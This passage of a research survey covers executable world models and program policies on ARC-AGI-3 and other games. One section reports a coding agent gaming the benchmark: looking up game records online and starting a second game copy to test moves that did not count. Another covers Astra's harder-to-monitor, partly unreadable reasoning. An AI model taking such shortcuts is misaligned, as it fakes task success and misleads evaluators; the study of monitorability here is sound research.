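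*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) moved from grids to two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. A single program for a whole video game is hard to write and repair. PoE-World therefore has a language model write many small programs, called experts, each of which predicts one aspect of the game, such as how the ball bounces. It combines them by multiplying their probabilities:

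P(next state) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives to the next state, and θᵢ is a weight the system fits to its observations. Suppose two experts each have a weight of 1. One gives a 90% chance that the ball goes up and 10% that it goes down, and the other gives 50% to each. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the combined prediction is still 90% up. An expert that gives even odds doesn't change the result, and a weight of 0 removes an expert. Because the predictions are probabilities, the method can handle games that involve chance.

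PoE-World learned its models from short demonstrations, and the models also worked on altered levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, an agent that planned with the learned model scored, while a language model that chose moves directly did not. A short expert is easier to check than a long program, but someone who understands every expert may still not know which one will prevail when they conflict, because that depends on the weights.

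Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a broader comparison with direct play in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They gave a language model a game's rules in English and some recorded play, and it wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move and detect the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method, then used this code to play out many possible continuations before each move. For games with hidden cards, the language model also wrote a function that guesses the hidden state from what a player has seen.

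The researchers used ten games, five of which had hidden information. They invented four of the ten so that the model couldn't have seen them before. In nine games, the agent with the code model matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. Much of this advantage presumably comes from the search, which can examine far more continuations than a language model can write out. But the search needs a simulator, and the program written by the language model provides one. The program also determines which moves are legal, which a language model playing directly often gets wrong.

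### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The DeepMind agent started from written rules, but a benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026 provides none. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the benchmark, describes abstract, turn-based games in which an agent must explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves and plan its actions. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games avoid language and factual knowledge. Each has several levels, and people can solve all of them.

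ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each level that an agent completes, the score compares its actions with those of people who were also playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

If the human baseline is 20 actions, an agent scores 25% if it takes 40 actions and 4% if it takes 100. It scores 100% whether it takes 10 or 20. Trying everything lowers an agent's score, because each experiment is also an action. The formula doesn't count computation between actions, so an agent can run its world model a million times without lowering its score.

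A score of 100% is well above ordinary human play. OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of the leading AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026).

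ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the failures of two later models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Often a model identified what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule. In the box game, this would be like noticing that the box had moved without concluding that walking into a box pushes it. Sometimes a model mistook the game for a familiar one, or completed a level without learning anything it could use on the next. In each case the model lacked an accurate, general account of the game, which an executable world model is supposed to provide.

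### An agent that has to predict before it acts

Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, built an agent of this kind on top of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read, edit and run files. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a workspace that starts with empty templates for three pieces of code. One predicts how the game changes, one converts between the screen and the program's own description of the game, and one plans. The agent fills in the templates as it plays.

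The workspace also contains programs that check the agent's work. The world-model verifier replays all earlier attempts and tests whether the model reproduces what appeared on the screen. The planner verifier tests whether the planner can finish the solved levels inside the model. The plan executor runs a plan in both the model and the real game, compares the two screens after each action, and stops at the first difference. In the box game, it would have stopped after the second move and given the agent a record of the mismatch.

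The agent also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules while keeping the model consistent with the record. DreamCoder and AlexNot calculate and minimise description length, whereas Rodionov only asks the agent to simplify and calls this a practical proxy.

He ran each of the 25 public games once, from a clean workspace.

| Model | Games fully solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
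| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 8 of 25 | 41.29% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 15 of 25 | 58.12% |

GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% without this software, but on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard with ARC Prize's own harness (the software around a language model that feeds it observations, runs its code and stores its notes). If the difference was similar for GPT-5.5, easier games explain only a small part of GPT-5.5's improvement, and most of it comes from the software Rodionov built around the model.

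The executable model may not have been responsible, because Codex also gave the language model a lasting memory, files and the ability to run any code. Single runs are also noisy. The weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100% on one game where GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%, and on another it solved seven of nine levels while GPT-5.5 solved four.

Rodionov also had to make sure that the agent was working out the rules and not looking them up. In an earlier version of his setup, the agent could recover the game's real name and search the web for it, and in one run it appears to have downloaded a record of someone else's play. In an older run, it appears to have started a second copy of the game, which it could have used to try out moves that didn't count. An agent that can do this has little reason to write its own simulator. Rodionov discarded those results, hid the names, cut off the internet and blocked second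 copies. He noticed that simpler agents, with fewer constraints on how they worked, were more likely to take such shortcuts.

### Does the agent need the program?

In July, Rodionov (2026) examined the system's components separately. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* compares four versions of a simpler Codex agent. All four can write and run Python at any time, but they differ in what they have to maintain during a game.

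| Version | What the agent has to maintain |
|---|---|
| Textual | A written description of the game |
| Executable | The description, a program that simulates the game, and planning code |
| Simplification | The same, with repeated prompts to simplify and generalise the program |
| Verification | The same, with fixed templates, checking programs, and a requirement to reproduce the recorded observations exactly |

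He tested each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, on the same 25 public games. Each of the 16 combinations played every game once, for a total of 400 runs, with no memory carried between runs.

Simply requiring a program didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the textual version beat the executable one at both levels of reasoning effort. The prompts to simplify improved the score in all but the weakest of the four settings. The verification version scored highest in all four, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. Using a better model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than switching versions.

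If the four versions were equally good and the settings independent, the chance of verification coming first every time would be 1 in 256. The settings share the same games, so they aren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. The study doesn't show which part of the verification version helped. That version added templates and checking programs along with the requirement for exact replay, and Rodionov didn't test verification without simplification.

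He then tried GPT-5.6 Sol. At the two highest effort settings, the verification version completed every level with an average efficiency score of about 99%, using fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At the highest setting, the textual version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the baseline. So a strong enough model could do without a lasting program, though the verification version still scored higher and could complete every level at a lower effort setting. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and Rodionov had no hidden games to test it on, so he claims only that it has saturated the public set.

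The textual version could still write throwaway scripts, so it doesn't show that code is unnecessary. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same 25 games in a harness that let the model keep its earlier reasoning but had no tools. The model scored 38.3%, while Rodionov's textual agent finished every level. The prompts and file storage also differ, but the size of the gap suggests that running code helps a great deal even when nobody asks for a world model.

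In Rodionov's experiments, the benefit of keeping a persistent program comes from checking it, and that benefit shrinks as the models improve. Someone who wants the program mainly to make the reasoning readable may soon have to spend extra computing time on it without getting better play.

Exact replay also suits these games unusually well. Buntz reports that ARC Prize describes them as bounded and deterministic, so a correct model should reproduce every frame. In a game with dice, even a perfect model would fail such a test, and the checker would have to score probabilities, as PoE-World does. Rodionov sees a risk even in deterministic games that an agent required to match every frame will spend its effort on visual details irrelevant to winning. Those details could then clutter the code that a person has to read.

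### The Duck

ARC Prize is also running a contest on ARC-AGI-3, with a prize for the best openly published entry at each of two milestones. Tufa Labs won the first milestone, which closed on 30 June 2026, with an agent called The Duck. The Duck uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run inside the contest's software without an outside service.

The Duck plays in a live Python session. Its software stores the state of the game in Python variables, and the model writes a few lines of code to examine them, runs the code, takes an action and looks at the result. It can view the board as an image, as a grid of characters or in zoomed-in regions. When the conversation gets too long, the software drops the oldest messages. The agent can write a world model but is not required to.

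ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools hurt the model's play and that it did better when it improvised. The team attributes its gains to better underlying models and to combining images and text. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that StochasticGoose, an earlier entry from the same lab, won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%.

This agrees with Rodionov's finding that extra structure doesn't automatically help. But it is the team's own account, and tools can hurt because they are badly designed. Rodionov's verification version, which came with several ready-made tools, did best. The difference may be because his tools test the agent's ideas about a game, whereas tools for reading the board build in someone else's ideas.

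Both runners-up show pictures of the board to Gemma-4-31B, another open model, and ask it to name its next actions directly instead of writing code. Murad's third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off. The second milestone closed on 30 September, and ARC Prize will announce the final results with those of its other contests on 4 December.

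### Astra and the memory it was allowed to keep

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the semi-private games in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, discards the model's private reasoning after each action but lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

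| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, Astra scores higher when it reasons more, and costs less because it needs fewer actions. In the adapter, reasoning effort makes almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the adapter's advantage may therefore come from keeping a fuller record of the game, and less from preserving hidden reasoning than the description suggests.

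The same kind of memory had helped GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed that the official harness made the model work out the game again at every action and dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Comparisons between models should therefore use 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, because both scores come from the official harness.

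In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It had no Python model of the game, but ARC Prize found that it had built a symbolic model in text. Astra wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand, which ARC Prize likens to a domain-specific language, to track the game's state and plan its moves.

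*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a note from the game s5i5 that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". ARC Prize explains that the note records the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. That explanation lets a reader guess that `L8` is level 8 and that mechanism 14 has length 1. Otherwise, `q2` is no clearer than `f17`. Ellis and colleagues similarly had to supply names for DreamCoder's functions, though they could run a function to find out what it did.

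Nobody can run Astra's note as a program, so if it gave mechanism 14 a length of 2 by mistake, an observer could not find the error through a replay and would have to wait for a move to go wrong. Even then, the fault might be in the note or in how Astra used it, as with Berman's English instructions for the ARC puzzles.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, calls the result vindicating. He also thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI knows yet. The notes show that Astra writes symbolic models, but not that its good moves depend on them.

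### What an observer can read

Rodionov's setup gives an observer the most to read: a program that predicts the game, a planner, and a record of every wrong prediction. The observer can run the code to see what the agent predicts will happen after a given move. If the agent's actions come from the planner, this prediction is also the reason for the action rather than a justification added afterwards.

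That condition isn't guaranteed. In the May version, the agent has direct access to the game and can act without the plan executor, although its instructions tell it to use the executor as early as possible. In the July version, the executor is among the files but no prompt mentions it, and nothing forces the agent to run the checks. An agent could keep a tidy world model on disk but choose its moves by reasoning that isn't in the model. An observer can test for this by running the planner from the same position and comparing its plan with the agent's moves.

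The Duck writes a series of small scripts. Each one shows exactly what the model computed from the board, such as the position of every red cell, but the hypothesis that led it to look at those cells may appear only in the surrounding text, or nowhere. A reader has to use the whole session to work out what the agent believes about the game. The software also drops old messages, so the early part of the session may no longer affect what the agent does.

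In Astra's standard harness, private reasoning disappears after every action, so Astra must record in its notes any plan or conclusion it will use later, unless it can work it out again from the visible record of moves. An observer who reads the notes and the record therefore sees everything Astra carries from one action to the next, including any plan. However, the shorthand in the notes is hard to read, and the reasoning within a single action remains hidden.

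The adapter removes that guarantee. Astra may still write notes, but it no longer depends on them, so an observer can't tell what they leave out. ARC Prize can store the preserved reasoning and send it back to OpenAI, but can't read it. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes the same arrangement at Anthropic and Google, where developers get the visible output, sometimes a summary of the reasoning, and an encrypted state that lets the model continue. Outsiders can therefore see the least of how Astra plays in the setting where it plays almost perfectly.

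OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor than that of earlier models, which Marcus calls "not great from a safety perspective". Even full access to the written reasoning might not show how Astra solved a problem, because it can do a lot without writing any. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on problems with no chain of thought allowed. It estimates that Astra gets tasks right half the time when they take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Many levels of an ARC game take a person less time than that, so Astra could conceivably work out a whole level without writing down any reasoning, and only its moves would be visible.

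## Programs that act: game players, controllers and visual questions

An executable world model predicts what a move will do, but the agent still has to choose a move. The rule it uses to choose an action from its observations is its policy. If the policy is a neural network, the agent may act for reasons nobody can read, even if its world model is clear. The alternative is to write the policy as a program that needs no network when it makes a decision, such as AlphaEvolve's one-line scheduling rule for Google's data centres.

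### A short program that imitates a network

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) found programs that drive a simulated racing car. Searching by lap score alone works badly because a small change to the code can turn a clean lap into a crash. So they first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a short program that imitates the network.

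1. The network drives a lap while the researchers record its sensor readings and actions.
2. A search tries short programs, adjusts the numbers in them, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
3. That program drives a lap. It may get into positions that the network never reached, such as heading for a wall, so the researchers ask the network what it would do there and add its answers to the record.
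4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the program's score stops improving.

Without step 3, the search found no program that could finish a race within its twelve-hour limit. It also failed without a template that the researchers supplied. The template allowed only programs built from PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for holding a quantity at a target, with optional `if` conditions to switch between them. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. In simpler notation, it is:

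```
target = 0.44 if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001 else 0.40
error = target - rpm
accelerate = (3.97 * error
              + 0.01 * sum_of_last_five_errors
              + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm))
```

Here `rpm` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and `track_position` runs from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other. If the car is off centre and the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, every term is zero. If the speed then drops to 0.39, the result is about 0.53, and 0.49 of that comes from the last term, so the program reacts mainly to changes in engine speed. The code also shows that the higher target hardly matters. On a track ten metres wide, the program would use it only if the car were within five millimetres of the centre line. This fits the paper's finding that programs with no `if` were only 0.04 seconds a lap slower on the easier training track.

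The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. Verma and colleagues could also prove properties of it automatically, for example that the acceleration never jumps by 0.49 or more between steps while the engine speed is nearly constant. The verification tools of the time could not handle their network.

The program steered more smoothly than the network. It was slower on both training tracks, but it finished four new tracks where the network crashed. This looked like good evidence that programs generalise better than networks.

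### Was it the program or the slow driving?

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the program coped with unfamiliar bends because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
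|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

Most of the cautious networks finished on the new tracks, and on the two harder ones they were faster than the program. The percentages exclude the majority of networks, which never learned to complete their training track (17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg). Even so, much of the original gap was due to the reward rather than the use of code.

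Rajabpour and colleagues found a similar problem with a comparison on Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) had presented LEAPS, a system whose Karel programs still worked on grids of 100 × 100 cells after training on grids no larger than 12 × 12. The networks it was compared with failed on the large grids, but some of them saw the whole grid, while the programs could only check the cells around the robot. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view plus its own last action, it solved four of the five tasks perfectly on the large grid. LEAPS solved two, and neither system solved the fifth task.

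In a third test, where a car had to leave a tight parking space, neither approach was reliable. Programs succeeded from 16% of the test positions and networks from 18%, though two of the 30 programs succeeded from every position and no network did.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs should have an advantage on tasks that need a data structure such as a queue, which neural networks struggle to learn. They used FunSearch to write a policy for a maze with few walls, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that solves mazes of any size. A neural network with memory solved about a tenth of the mazes. The comparison is not quite fair, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. FunSearch's language model had also presumably seen the algorithm many times in training.

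### Tests of readability

Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment, and relied instead on the form of their programs. The LEAPS paper went further and asked people to read and edit its programs for three Karel tasks on which the programs did badly. Editing required only a basic understanding of programming, and the participants' edits improved the programs, which is direct evidence that they understood enough of the code to find a fault. It helps that Karel's language consists of plain commands and tests such as `turnLeft` and `frontIsClear`.

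In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure interpretability without studies with people, which are expensive. They made about 40,000 small policies, including formulas, decision trees and tiny networks, that imitate larger networks. They rewrote these policies as step-by-step Python, then measured how long a computer took to make one decision and how many bytes the code filled. They used the time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision by hand, and the size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

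Trees were faster than networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters, much as Lipton had argued. No single type of policy had the best balance of performance and simplicity on every task. A small network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at the video game Pong.

These measures show how easily a person can work through a program's steps, but not whether those steps mean anything. FunSearch's bin-packing rule c14 is only a few lines long, so it would probably score well on both, yet specialists could not explain it from its code.

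*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. One of its rules for ordering jobs in a workshop is:

if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, then use MWR

MWR means starting with the job that has the most work remaining. According to the paper, the rule chooses MWR when many operations are available (AO) and their durations vary little (ST). This fairly summarizes the two largest coefficients but omits the other three measurements, which together can reverse the decision. The paper argues that such rules are more interpretable than networks and leaves studies with people to future work.

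### Language models that write whole players

Imitation requires a trained network and a small language to search, but a large language model can write a policy directly in Python. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on 16 one-player text games.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, was given a description of each game and asked to write a function that takes the board as text and returns a move. The function then played the game, and the next prompt included any illegal moves and rewards. A version scored 0 if it made an illegal move, and otherwise 0.5 plus half its reward, so the search favoured legal play first and good play second. The search took an average of 89 rounds per game. The finished programs play without calling a language model.

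Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.673 when the model chose the moves itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.707, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.844 at high reasoning effort. The programs and GPT-5.2 both had perfect scores in eight games. The results for the other eight are below.

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Peg jumping | 1.000 | 0.429 |
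| Fifteen puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

The programs' overall lead depends on the peg-jumping game, where 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were illegal. Without that game, GPT-5.2 would be slightly ahead. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times, compared with 20 for the programs, so the small differences mean little. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The difference in cost is much clearer. Running GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing, excluding the one-time cost of writing them.

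Code fell furthest behind GPT-5.2 at Bandit, in which the player has to find out by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. Gemini didn't write a good enough player, but programs can handle this kind of problem. AutoHarness itself uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, to decide which version of a program to revise next.

The Minesweeper program shows what a reader can learn from such code. It first looks for squares that must be safe. If one clue puts exactly one mine in squares A and B, and another puts exactly one mine in A, B and C, then C is safe. When no square is certain, it picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. According to a comment in the code, the program assumes ten mines, as on a standard 8 × 8 board, so a reader who wants to use it on another board knows which number to change.

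For two-player games, which often require a search through the opponent's possible replies, Lou and colleagues used code only to check that moves were legal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the moves. The check was useful because illegal moves had caused 78% of the model's losses in a chess contest. With it, Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

### Rock-paper-scissors and poker

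*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses complete programs to play two-player games. Its system keeps a pool of programs and calculates which mix of them is hardest to beat. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the programs' code, or a summary of it, and writes a new program to beat that mix. The new program joins the pool, and the process repeats 20 times.

The final mixes played 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written bots. Random play is safe but never exploits a weak opponent, so a good player has to detect patterns. The best version won by 160 points on average, and its worst result was a 38-point loss. A 27-billion-parameter language model that predicted each move won by 193 on average, but its worst loss was 67 points and it needed 1,000 model calls per match. Neural policies trained by trial and error lost by 109 on average.

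In a small version of poker with six cards, the programs lost 4.4 points per match to a nearly perfect player, while the neural policies lost 58.4. Against an opponent that never folds, the programs won 110 points, and the nearly perfect player won only 62 because it doesn't adapt to its opponent. Hennes and colleagues don't know whether the method would work in much larger games such as Stratego or StarCraft.

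The strongest single rock-paper-scissors program is about 340 lines long. It runs 32 predictors and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. A predictor with twice the score of each of the others therefore gets 32 times the vote of each, enough to outvote the other 31 combined. Hennes and colleagues describe the code as well commented, and its general strategy is easy to follow.

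The comments are less reliable about details. They describe a predictor named `meta_imitation` as the program's most critical one. It guesses which of five methods the opponent is using to predict the program's moves. For one of the five, it looks up the opponent's last move as `('ROCK',)`, but the table stores it as `'ROCK'`, so the lookup finds nothing and the predictor makes no prediction. In the poker program, the description of a function called `restart` says it adapts the bot's "bravery", but the function only records which player is which. A reader who trusted the comments would miss both problems, though they can be found by following the code.

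### When nobody can write the rules

All these programs receive named measurements or a board written as text. A photograph is a grid of colour values, and nobody knows how to write readable rules for identifying which of those values make up a chair. One solution is to let the program call neural networks for the steps that require vision, much as Li and colleagues proposed for the ARC puzzles.

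*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses this approach to answer questions about images. A language model receives the question and a list of functions, then writes a short Python program that calls them. According to *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024), these functions include object detection and depth estimation, and each one runs a pretrained network.

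Suppose the question is "Is there a chair for everyone in this photo?" A program in this style would be:

```
photo = ImagePatch(image)
people = photo.find("person")
chairs = photo.find("chair")
answer = "yes" if len(chairs) >= len(people) else "no"
```

If the photo shows five people and five chairs, with one chair half hidden by a table, `find("chair")` might return only four. The program then compares four with five and returns "no". Someone who prints the results of each line can see that the comparison was correct but the chair count was wrong, and can see which chair is missing. But they can't see why the detector missed it, because that step happened inside a network. Whether a stool or a bench counts as a chair also depends on the network, since the code doesn't define it.

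A network that answered the question directly might give the same wrong answer without showing whether it had miscounted or misunderstood the question. Surís and colleagues make this point about models that don't separate seeing from reasoning. They reported that ViperGPT achieved the best results of the time on several visual tasks without further training. However, the 2024 paper found that ViperGPT's performance depended heavily on examples people wrote for each set of questions, and proposed generating the examples automatically.

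Programs can control robots in the same way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes Code as Policies, an earlier project in which a language model writes programs that take the output of a vision system and set the robot's movements. A person can read in the program what the robot will do if there is a cup on the left, but not how the vision system detects the cup.

### Five problems at AtCoder

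In 2026, an OpenAI system competed in an exhibition match against some of the world's best competitive programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where contestants answer each problem by writing a program. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system won both divisions. In the seven-hour algorithm division, it solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

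The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the final scores as 8,300 points for OpenAI and 4,300 for the best human. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists problems A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each. Since no human solved C or E, the best human must have solved A, B and D. The system needed about three hours for D and longer for E, after several failed attempts. An OpenAI researcher said it was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness and no internet access. OpenAI also sponsored the event.

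The submitted programs can be read and run like any others, but the code need not explain why the method works. Przemysław Dębiak, a competitor known as Psyho, described these problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Most of the difficulty is in finding a method and seeing why it always gives the right answer quickly enough. That reasoning took place in the network. An expert may be able to reconstruct it from the program, as the FunSearch researchers did with the symmetry in their cap-set function, or may only be able to confirm that the program passes the tests.

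### What programs can do without a network

Programs alone have raced simulated cars, solved puzzles, played rock-paper-scissors and a small form of poker, and assigned jobs in data centres. Frozen code skills have also controlled a robot to move objects. In each case, a person or a simulator had already turned the situation into a manageable set of meaningful inputs, and a score showed which programs worked. Meaningful inputs aren't always enough. Kohler and colleagues gave their policies the positions of objects in Atari games instead of raw images. Some of the readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 such inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

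Programs that call networks have answered questions about images and controlled robots from camera input. The chess and board-game players in *AutoHarness* also combine a program with a network, but in them the network chooses the moves and the program checks them.

Neither approach has produced a readable policy for open conversation. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games in which players write free text, such as Mafia, where players try to work out who is lying. Almost any sentence is a legal move in these games, so checking legality achieves little. A program that played well would need rules for what each sentence means and how the other players will take it. It could instead call a language model for every reply, but the network would then determine what to say, and the code would show only when the program requested a reply and what information it passed on.

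## Whether programs stay readable as they grow

Most of the programs in the earlier cases fit on a few pages. A general reasoner made of code would be far longer and might be no easier to understand than the neural network it was meant to replace.

### Are the matrices the problem?

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 1a3orn (2023) argued that building AI from something other than neural networks would not make it much easier to understand. Any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent what people write about, which is nearly everything, so 1a3orn expected it to be very hard to interpret, at least at first. 1a3orn was replying to people on the forum who often complained that neural networks consist of "giant inscrutable matrices", huge tables of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Some had concluded that researchers should build AI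 from something else, but 1a3orn thought the difficulty came from how much a network has to represent, not from the tables.

In the post, 1a3orn also doubts that a readable alternative exists. Thousands of specialists spent years writing separate programs for translation, speech and image recognition, and neural networks overtook those programs within a few years. Brains, like neural networks, consist of huge numbers of simple connected units. 1a3orn thinks matrices are the easiest such systems to study, because they are digital files that anyone can copy and they compute in fixed steps, whereas neurons fire asynchronously. Researchers had already found single units in a network that respond to an idea such as Catholicism, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

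Someone who favours programs can answer that a system's size matters less than how much of it a person has to read to settle a given question. Code is divided into named modules, and tests record what each module should do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) gives the example of Bun, his program for running JavaScript, which had grown to 535,496 lines, excluding comments. He began it in 2021, and five years later a team was still adding features and fixing bugs.

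But a person can understand a program like Bun in different ways. One is to understand a single part of it. For example, the function `canMergeSymbols` decides what to do when a file declares the same name twice. If the file is in TypeScript and the first declaration was an import, the second replaces it. Anyone who programs can read and understand this in a minute.

Predicting how the whole program behaves is much harder. Bun has to release each piece of memory exactly once. If it releases memory too early or twice, it can crash, and if it never releases it, the machine gradually runs out. Whether one function handles memory correctly depends on every other function that still needs the same memory. The team reviewed memory handling by hand, ran automatic checks on every change and tested Bun around the clock with generated inputs, but memory bugs still got through. One crash happened only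 if a user reset a compression stream while Bun was still writing to it.

A reader may also want to know why the code is there. The comment on the import rule reads "Presumably this is because the imports may be type-only". Whoever wrote it understood what the rule does but was guessing why TypeScript has it, and nothing else in the function shows whether the guess is right.

Modules and names mainly help a reader understand one part of a program. 1a3orn's argument is strongest for parts that nobody knows how to write as readable code, such as a rule that recognises a chair in a photograph. It is weaker for plain facts, such as the capital of every country. A network and a table can both store these, but a person can check or correct a single row of the table.

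### Agents that extend their own code

The case for modules also assumes that whoever writes the code keeps it organized. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write programs that compete at games such as poker and tank combat. In each 15-round tournament, a model gets up to 30 turns to edit its code before each round and receives the game logs afterward. Nothing else carries over between rounds except the model's files, including any notes it saved there, so it has to be able to navigate its own code.

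Across 1,680 tournaments, the number of files grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, GPT-5 created 21 and o3 fewer than five. Many had names like `analyze_round_13_v2.py`. To measure redundancy, Yang and colleagues counted the files whose names began like another file's. These made up 59% of the files for Qwen3-Coder and 35% for the Claude Sonnet models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created 18 files that it never used again after the round in which it made them.

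Yang and colleagues write that the number of files soon levels off in projects run by people, but they didn't measure this. The contest also encouraged clutter, because models could keep information only by saving it to a file. Leftover analysis scripts don't make the competing program harder to follow. Clutter didn't stop a model from winning, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall, while o3, which had the fewest files, came third.

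In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' code itself and compared it with human projects. They wrote 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and then three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every function at the first stage has a lot to rewrite at the second. At each stage, the agent sees only the new request and its existing code, not the conversation in which it wrote that code or the tests.

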